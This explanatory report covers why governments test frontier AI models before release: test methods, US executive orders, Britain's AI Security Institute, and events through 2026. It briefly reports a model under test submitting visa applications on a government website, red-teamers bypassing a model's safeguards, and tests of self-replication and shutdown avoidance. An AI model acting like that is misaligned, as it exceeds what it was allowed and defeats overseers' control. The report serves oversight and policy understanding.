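# Why governments test advanced AI before release, and the evidence they rely on

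## What is pre-deployment testing, and which governments ask for it?

Pre-deployment testing means checking an artificial intelligence (AI) model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its developer releases it. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do much of this work themselves. Governments have taken part since 2023, when Britain and the United States each founded an AI safety institute, a state body that studies and tests advanced models. Other countries followed, and a few legally require some form of testing. Testers check whether a model can help with hacking or with biological or chemical weapons. They also look for signs of loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against its operators' instructions in ways they cannot readily stop. Officials in China also want to know whether a model produces forbidden political content.

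### Frontier models and release

Most of these policies concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Because that level keeps rising, lawmakers need something they can measure, and many have settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, and California's law on frontier AI starts at 10^26. Anyone with the developer's records can count operations before any testing, but the count is only a rough guide to what the model can do. In June 2026, the US government chose a different measure in Executive Order 14409, which defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. Officials therefore need a test result to know whether a model qualifies.

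Developers usually release a new model in steps, first to their own staff, then to selected partners, and then to customers and the public. Some also publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone can then run a copy, so the model can't be recalled. A model that runs only on its developer's servers is easier to withdraw. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Trump administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities.

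A testing policy therefore has to specify which step the testing comes before. The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), provides for up to 30 days of government access before a developer gives a covered model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public launch. It sets no such period before the developer's own staff start using the model. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate for models to be examined before deployment "both internally and externally".

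An incident that Anthropic disclosed in October shows why governments worry about internal use. A model the company was testing submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The department processed none of them. A review at public launch does nothing about accidents during a developer's own earlier tests. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published that month by Britain's AI Security Institute, similarly describes risks as now emerging earlier, during development.

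### How a test works

Testers begin with a danger, such as a break-in to a company's network, and work out which tasks an attacker would have to complete. They give the model those tasks, or harmless stand-ins, along with the tools an attacker would have. Then they score the results and compare them with a threshold, ideally one they chose before seeing any scores. If the model scores above the threshold, the developer can add safeguards, limit who gets access or postpone the release. If it falls short, the testers have some evidence that the model lacks the ability, at least with the tools and time they gave it.

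Test results depend heavily on how many attempts the tester allows. Suppose a model completes a certain attack in 5% of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will usually record a failure. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. An attacker who can easily retry has that higher chance of success, so a threshold means little unless the testers state how many attempts they allowed, which tools they supplied and whether they switched off the model's safeguards.

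Testers use three main kinds of test to answer different questions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as a few hundred exam questions on virology or a series of practice computer systems to break into, with a fixed scoring rule. Testers can run the same benchmark on every new model, which keeps costs down and lets them compare results over time. However, a score does not directly measure how much harm a model could cause, because a real attack involves obstacles that the tasks leave out.

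Red-teaming is an open-ended search for failures. Experts, sometimes helped by other AI models, try to persuade the model to answer requests it would normally refuse, trick it with disguised requests or get it to act against its instructions. A red team can discover problems that no benchmark's designers thought of. The results depend heavily on the team's skill and time, so a report of no failures may mean that the model is safe or that the team missed them.

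An uplift trial measures people working with the model. Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task with an AI model than with other tools, such as a web search. Researchers assign volunteers at random to two groups, give only one group the model, and set both the same task or a safe substitute for it. In the simplest version,

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it.

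This method comes closest to measuring what a government wants to know, because it excludes help people could have found anyway. It is also slow and expensive, and small trials give imprecise results. In a hypothetical trial with 20 people in each group, 8 succeed with the model and 5 without it, a measured uplift of 15 percentage points. A standard 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −14 to +44 points, so an official could use the result to justify either alarm or calm.

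### Who does the testing

The developer knows the model best and can test it at every stage of training, but it has a product to sell. An outside auditor is more independent, though it usually depends on the developer for access and often for its fee. Government testers can use secret information, such as what foreign hackers can currently do. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, sets the threshold for a covered model.

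Government testing has drawbacks for developers. Congressional Research Service analysts pointed out that participating companies may gain closer cooperation with security agencies, but may also face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results. They added that attackers could target federal systems that hold these details.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has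 since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Four degrees of compulsion

The mildest arrangement is invited access, in which a developer voluntarily lets government testers examine a model. The main US testing body, which is part of the Commerce Department, works this way. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in October 2026. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), said the agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after public release.

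A government can go further and require developers to report the results of their own tests, though it does not choose those tests. President Biden's administration imposed such a duty under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). President Trump rescinded the underlying order on his first day back in office. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Ziosi (2026) argued in *Trust but Verify* that how California applies the law will affect AI governance well outside the state.

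Under compulsory testing, the law requires a model to be tested before release, whether by the developer, an auditor or a state laboratory. The developer can then release the model without anyone's approval, whereas under licensing a government must approve it first.

The table places six governments on this scale as of December 2026. Each has a single label, although a government can apply different degrees to different products.

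| Government | Degree of compulsion | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Invited access | Developers may offer federal testers early access; California separately compels large developers to publish summaries of their own risk assessments. |
| Britain | Invited access | The AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. |
| European Union | Compulsory tests | Developers of the most capable models must test them and document the work; the EU's AI Office can run its own evaluations. |
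| China | Close to licensing | Providers of chatbots and similar public services must complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch. |
| South Korea | Compulsory reporting | Developers of models above a compute threshold must assess risks and submit the results to the government. |
| India | No compulsion | Government guidelines encourage developers to assess risks. |

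Most governments interested in testing invite it rather than require it. The table splits evenly only because it includes the main exceptions and counts the EU as one government. Japan, Singapore, Canada and Australia have all set up AI safety institutes without requiring developers to submit frontier models to them. Britain's institute said in October that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

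The Congressional Research Service listed three gaps in the voluntary US framework: major developers may decline, officials may define covered models too narrowly, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

The United States is the hardest country to classify. The June executive order expressly rules out reading its testing provisions as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Yet Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirement in Executive Order*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, lists the order as a testing requirement. Hashim and colleagues went further, describing a Senate bill that would make release depend on government approval as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach".

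Their reading has some merit, because a company that has watched the government make Anthropic suspend a model may not feel free to refuse an invitation. But a licensing law would normally give a developer a published standard to meet and a formal decision to appeal, and this kind of pressure provides neither. "Invited access" correctly describes the legal position, though declining may harm the developer.

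A duty to report incidents is different from a duty to test. Officials learn from incident reports what has already gone wrong, but a reporting rule does not require anyone to look for problems before a release. In October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that they must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported the demand. Aydogan noted that the statement named no penalties.

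### How to infer a motive

Governments rarely explain fully why they want a test, so outsiders have to infer their reasons from indirect signs. Four signs are useful here, though each can be misleading.

*President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet on the June order, lists the aims as strengthening cybersecurity, protecting critical infrastructure and keeping the United States ahead in AI. These aims mix security with commercial ambition. Officials also choose their words for an audience, and "security" may win over people who dislike "regulation".

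*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished its testing framework in August 2026, weeks after AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into real companies. The break-ins do not explain the framework's date, because Trump had ordered it on 2 June and set a 60-day deadline then. They may have changed how seriously people took the work.

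A government's tests are a more reliable sign of its worries than its speeches, because testing takes up testers' time. The American framework measures hacking ability, which fits a worry about cyberattacks much better than one about biological weapons or political speech. The choice of tests can still mislead, because governments also test what they know how to measure.

Finally, it matters who sees the results. A government may publish them to reassure voters or put pressure on companies, or keep them secret to guard military knowledge. Secrecy also helps officials and companies avoid criticism. Forlini's (2026) *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* reports that the White House planned to share its framework only with a select group of companies. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing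 AI models remains hidden*.

These signs can conflict even for a single decision. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Britain's AI Security Institute has typically tested such models before their public release. But *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), drawing on reporting by *Politico*, says the White House reportedly asked both companies to keep the models from the British until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which suggests a concern with hacking. A senior official, however, gave nationality as the reason, saying "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

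Keeping British testers out looks more like a wish to control American technology than an effort to catch dangerous abilities before release, since a second experienced team would help with that. But a security official might make the same request so that as few people as possible knew about a new hacking ability before defenders had prepared for it. Both motives could be at work, in one official or in several who agreed on the request for different reasons. Later conduct would help to separate them. If the British regularly received access after the American tests ended and before the public did, caution would be the better explanation. If they were still shut out after those tests, a wish for control would become a more likely explanation.

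## Why did the United States and Britain begin state testing in 2023?

State testing grew out of voluntary commitments by AI companies. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised at the White House to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, for biological and cyber risks and for social harms such as bias. ChatGPT had been released less than eight months earlier, and in May hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

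The commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and they set no penalty for a breach. Each company decided how much testing was enough. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

President Biden made part of this a legal duty on 30 October, when he signed Executive Order 14110, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (Executive Office of the President, 2023). In it, he called for ways to "mitigate risks from these systems before they are put to use". He also wrote that the speed of progress "compels the United States to lead in this moment".

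### How the order worked

Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government collect information from industry. He told the Commerce Department to start demanding reports within 90 days, to support national defence and protect critical infrastructure. Relying on a defence law narrowed the policy, because it gave officials much stronger grounds for asking about weapons and hacking than about biased hiring software. Being able to demand information also did not give them the power to approve products.

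The duty applied to any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defines this as a broadly capable model that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model also counts if someone could easily modify it to perform that well. The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

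Officials could not apply that definition without testing a model first. As a stopgap, the order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the main threshold in about 12 days (10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds).

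Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, its best model in 2023. That is a fifth of the main threshold. Biden was therefore regulating the next generation of general-purpose models, assuming that more computation would make them more dangerous.

A company above the threshold had to tell the Commerce Department what it was training, how it protected the work from attackers, who held the model's weights and how they guarded them. It also had to report the results of its red-team tests and what it had done about any problems. NIST had 270 days to write guidance for those tests. Until the guidance was ready, companies had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on biological weapons, software flaws, self-replication and the use of software tools to influence real or virtual events, so a company that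 had run no such tests had no results to report.

Even an alarming result would not have stopped a release, because the order set no passing score or waiting period and did not require developers to get approval. A company could have reported that its model helped novices with weapons and launched it the next day, but officials would have known about the problem and could have pressed the company to fix it.

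Some officials described the policy as stricter than it was. When the reporting duty took effect in January 2024, Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies needed to meet that bar. The order set no such bar, and companies did not yet have a common standard for their tests. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

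### The dangers and the evidence

Biden listed many harms in the order, from fraud and disinformation to lost jobs. The reporting duty covered few of them, and its interim list of tests omitted the best-documented harm.

| Danger | What developers had to report at first | Evidence in late 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Any tests of whether a model made them easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use | Red-teaming by experts and short exercises; no published controlled trial |
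| Hacking | Any tests of whether a model could find and exploit software flaws | Long experience of human hackers; little sign that models could attack well on their own |
| Loss of control | Any tests of self-replication | Early tests in which GPT-4 could not copy itself or gather resources; otherwise theory and forecasts |
| Discrimination | Nothing specific | Documented cases in hiring, housing and healthcare |

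The wording of the order reflects this difference. Biden wrote that irresponsibly deployed systems "have reproduced and intensified existing inequities", but he discussed weapons and escape from human control in terms of what models might do. Leaving discrimination out of the interim tests does not prove that officials cared less about it. Much of the harm arises when an employer or landlord uses a system to make decisions about people, and a test of a general model before release would largely miss that. Biden addressed discrimination elsewhere in the order, mainly by pressing agencies to enforce existing law.

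The case for testing models for biological risks rested on a projection. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee what the company had found in six months of work with biosecurity experts. Existing models could supply some of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from this, Amodei warned that models might supply the missing steps within two to three years. Anthropic understandably published few details, so outsiders could not check the finding or the trend. The first controlled uplift trials appeared only in 2024.

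The risk of losing control of AI was even more speculative. Before GPT-4's release in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, tested whether the model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, and found it ineffective at all three. The result gave no evidence of present danger, but it was only weak reassurance about later models because the testers had a preliminary version without special training for the task.

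Biden's instructions show that officials still had much to learn. He gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction. He also told the Defense Department to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The reporting duty began before the evaluation or the study was due.

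That order of events is easier to defend for a reporting rule than for a ban, because reporting places little burden on a large developer and can produce the evidence that officials lack. The interim version's weakness was that its evidence depended on which tests each company had chosen to run.

At the time, people judging Biden's motives disagreed mainly about regulation itself. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, welcomed the order as a major step and said Congress still had to legislate. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, called it a "red tape wishlist" that would keep new competitors out of the market. Other critics later suspected that philanthropic funders worried about extinction had steered the order. NetChoice's complaint may apply to other parts of the very long order, but it is a poor description of how the reporting duty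 affected most start-ups. A start-up building a general-purpose model had nothing to report until it planned a training run several times larger than GPT-4's, unless it owned an enormous computing cluster. The complaint is stronger for biology start-ups, which could pass the lower threshold for biological models with a far smaller run.

### Why Britain chose an institute without legal powers

Two days after Biden signed the order, Britain opened the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Representatives of more than 25 territories, including China, the European Union and the United States, signed a declaration on cooperation over frontier AI, according to IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but did not require any tests. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China,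 agreed with leading developers that states should help test new models before and after release, but this agreement was also not legally binding.

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had announced Britain's AI Safety Institute a week earlier. He said governments should not rely on companies "marking their own homework". But he declined to regulate quickly, asking how Britain could write "laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". The institute's stated mission was to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI", which implied that the government could not predict how AI would advance.

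Before the summit, ministers published evidence from the Government Office for Science, which had set out scenarios for 2030. The office concluded that nobody could rule out an existential threat from future systems, but added that many experts thought such a threat very unlikely. British officials were therefore building an institution to gather evidence about a danger they knew mostly from forecasts.

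Sunak also had practical reasons to avoid compelling developers. Nearly all the leading ones were American, and the institute needed both their models and recruits from their industry. Friendly relations also served his diplomatic ambitions. In June 2023 he had told a London technology conference that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation.

The Conservative government may not have meant testing to stay voluntary. Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* mentioned persistent rumours that the government was preparing a bill to make safety assessments compulsory. Rumours are weak evidence, but if these were right, ministers saw voluntary testing as a first stage.

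Elon Musk, who had recently founded the AI company xAI, said at Bletchley that he wanted an independent referee who could watch the leading companies and raise concerns. In an open letter to Sunak, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and academics called the summit a "missed opportunity" that had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI. Vice-President Kamala Harris said in London on the summit's first day that harms already under way could also "feel existential" to the people who suffered them. One of her examples was an older person who loses health cover because of a faulty algorithm. The invitations and the agenda support the complaint about priorities, but they don't show that Sunak used distant dangers to distract from present ones, since his institute could examine a new model more easily than an employer's treatment of its staff.

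### The first agreements and tests

Voluntary access proved slow to arrange. *Politico* reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had not yet given the British institute their newest models before release. That month Britain and the United States agreed to develop tests together. In May, Britain and South Korea hosted a follow-up summit in Seoul, where 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks. The companies said they would define which risks were intolerable and would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Each company was free to set its own limits.

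The American institute signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. They gave it access to major new models before and after release, for research and testing. The British and American institutes then jointly tested the biological, cyber and software-development abilities of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and tried to break its safeguards. The American testers got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic released the model in October, and the institutes published their results in November. A similar test of OpenAI's o1 followed in December. The agreements therefore gave governments and developers information earlier than the public, who learned the results only after the product was on sale.

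Britain's institute, as an invited tester, later reportedly found several serious vulnerabilities that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and these were fixed before the model's launch. Developers have good reason to welcome such help, which partly explains why access improved without a law.

### Why "safety" became "security"

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed the body the AI Security Institute (AISI). He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of defence and foreign-policy officials. The government said the institute would concentrate on "serious AI risks with security implications", including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

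Kyle's officials presented this as a sharper focus that would also help the economy, under a headline about tackling security risks "to unleash growth". The timing suggests a diplomatic motive as well. Three days earlier in Paris, US Vice-President JD Vance had said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain had both declined to sign the declaration from the summit there. The new American administration preferred the word "security" to "safety". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to the explicit exclusion of bias.

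Loss of control stayed on the institute's agenda, which suggests that the rebranding changed less than its critics feared, at least outside the subject of bias. In November 2026 AISI wrote to the prime minister about AI systems that might improve themselves without human involvement. It warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

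### The law that has not arrived

Labour planned to go beyond an institute, and its 2024 manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. Kyle had said in February 2024 that a Labour government would use a statutory code to make companies share information about their tests.

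After Labour won the election that July, the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, mentioned requirements on developers of the most powerful models. But Taylor Wessing found no AI bill in the accompanying notes. In May 2026 ministers announced 37 bills but no plans to regulate AI further, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. One bill would let businesses try out innovative products, including AI, under temporarily relaxed rules.

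Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and moved AISI into a new department close to his own office. He also gave Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, a seat in cabinet. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that could not decide how far its rules should go. Narayan had told Labour's conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", partly because, he said, copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said this was an overstatement. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, but the law does not ban training itself. Narayan's argument also does not apply to models trained abroad. Getty Images dropped a training claim against Stability AI after accepting that it had no evidence of training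 in Britain.

A few days later, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) sounded more willing to act. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but argued that laws achieve little if the state lacks the expertise to enforce them. He compared AISI with the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors after earlier laws on child labour had failed. The comparison also supports his critics, because Parliament gave those inspectors a legal right to enter mills, whereas AISI needs an invitation.

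Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified the same weakness in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It praised AISI's work but warned that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release", and that Britain had no power to stop a deployment. The committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of compulsory incident reports and of independent checks on companies' safety claims. In September, the White House had already asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers, which showed that a foreign government can also interfere with voluntary access.

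Burnham responded to the growing pressure on 30 November by calling for international agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. These would form a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) offers AISI's help with independent evaluation and asks companies to be transparent, but does not compel them. It also mentions £500 million of new money, to be shared between frontier testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services. *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) replied that principles do not have the force of law.

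Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence agency MI6, joined the disagreement in early December by calling for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before release. She warned that "Released models cannot be recalled", according to Constantin (2026), in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*. She also compared AISI's annual budget of £80 million with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion, a ratio of about 1 to 25,000.

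The next day Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected compulsory testing. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law, as Corbett reported in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (2026). He also argued that British rules could leave the country without access to technology developed overseas, including some it needed for its own defence, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

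His argument is strongest against a law that would slow or block new models. Britain is a small part of the market for American developers, so a company could plausibly launch there late or not at all. The argument is less persuasive against a law that only requires developers to give testers access, because Anthropic and OpenAI already do so by agreement. The European Union has made testing compulsory and the same companies still sell there, although its market is several times larger than Britain's.

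Open-weight models, which Metreweli also wanted tested, are harder for any one country to control because users can download them from abroad. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A British testing law could do little about such models unless other governments adopted similar rules. That is a good reason to seek an international agreement, but Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait until the G20 leaders' meeting in November 2027 to act.

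## Why did the Trump administration drop testing and then return to it?

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which ended the duty to report test results. Three days later he gave his reasons in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), without mentioning testing, hacking or weapons. He called the policies he was revoking "barriers to American AI innovation", said AI should be free from "engineered social agendas", and made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told three advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever got in the way of the new policy.

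Promoting innovation is a weak reason for ending the reporting duty, since the duty placed little burden on large developers. The phrase about social agendas suggests that Trump's advisers had other parts of Biden's order in mind, such as its instructions on hiring and housing, and the reporting duty was revoked along with them.

The government never quite stopped testing. The AI Safety Institute lost its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, and became CAISI, but it kept its agreements with developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to Goldman (2026), in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, judged it underfunded compared with similar bodies abroad. Trump had therefore ended compulsory reporting but left voluntary testing in place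 as a low priority.

### Mythos and the banks

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to trusted partners. The company said the model could find and exploit zero-day flaws, which a program's makers do not yet know about, in every major operating system and web browser. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives to discuss the danger, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Banks use the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else, so such a tool could threaten many of them at once.

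Bessent took his concerns to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that she was receptive and helped reopen contact with Anthropic. Relations had collapsed earlier in the year, when the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In response, the administration put Anthropic on a national security blacklist. This history makes the reversal more credible as a sign of real alarm, because officials had good political reason to dismiss a warning from Anthropic as marketing.

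*Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that CAISI announced its agreements with three more developers on 5 May, then deleted the details from its website within days. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the White House was studying an order under which models would reach the public only once "proven safe — just like an FDA drug". A company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Such an order would have been much stricter than anything Biden had imposed. Wiles reportedly played down Hassett's remarks inside the administration.

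David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March, gave the opposing view on the same network. He said Chinese and other foreign models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months, so the country should strengthen its own computer systems. If he was right, requiring a licence for American models would give defenders six months at most. That time would still be valuable to a bank with thousands of flaws to fix, and people who accepted Sacks's forecast could still want the government to see new models early. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether early access would lead to government control.

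### The order Trump cancelled

By late May officials had a draft order, and the White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that staff called it off about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it". He said that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

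Sacks had called the president that morning without telling the officials who had negotiated the text. He reportedly argued that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement in practice. Görgen, citing *The Washington Post*, adds that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. A source told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted".

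Görgen suspects commercial motives and points out that Musk's own AI company, xAI, stood to gain from the order's collapse. xAI had agreed to government testing only two weeks earlier, so Musk is unlikely to have objected to every kind of test. He may have objected to the length of the review. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that the draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners received it, and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. Neil Chilson of the think tank Abundance Institute noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. With a 90-day review, testers might have had all six waiting at once.

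Bessent, Wiles and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, regarded Mythos as a security emergency, while Sacks and his allies in venture capital wanted to protect an industry competing with China. Not all of Trump's voters sided with industry. Days before the ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the populist right had urged the president to make testing compulsory, but he shelved even the voluntary version.

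Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that the cancellation would not keep the government out of AI. They predicted that officials would still get access through private channels and would improvise rules under pressure after a serious threat. That prediction held up well, though Frazier was defending something close to his own idea, having earlier proposed a similar review period.

### What the June order set up

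Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. Negotiators had cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30 and added the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult. Most of the order, Executive Order 14409, concerns the government's own computers. Section 3 covers testing. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the agency that protects civilian networks 60 days to design a system with the following steps.

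1. The agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The NSA's director sets the threshold for a covered frontier model after consulting the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, among others.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on reaches that level.
3. If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before any release to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the company's secrets.
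4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They receive the model early so that they can use it to secure critical infrastructure.

Keeping the benchmark secret denies attackers a guide to what the NSA considers dangerous, but it also means developers cannot work out for themselves whether a model is covered. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", according to the text in the Federal Register, so they may also withhold them.

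Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer a week. Section 3 sets no passing score and grants no power to delay a release, so it works mainly by giving defenders a head start. A bank that gets a model a month before criminals do can look for holes in its own systems and repair them. In another section, Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury would also run a clearinghouse to coordinate searching for software flaws and distributing repairs.

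The clause ruling out a licence governs only how to read Section 3, so officials cannot cite that section as authority for a licensing scheme. It does not limit powers that agencies hold under other laws, which Section 5 preserves. Section 5 also denies anyone a right to enforce the order against the government in court. Anthropic learned ten days later that officials could still demand a licence.

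Reactions depended on whether people believed the order was really voluntary. Senator Bernie Sanders believed it was, and said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called voluntarism a "continuing fiction" and warned that officials could use such an order to control other aspects of AI, including content (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The CSIS analysts doubted that the order would change much in practice, because the main developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models.

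### How officials stopped Fable 5 and delayed GPT-5.6

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model in the same family as Mythos with added safeguards against hacking. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test those safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release.

On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required a licence before any foreign national, abroad or inside the United States, could use Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. The export rule also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably separate American users from foreign ones, so it switched off both models for everybody.

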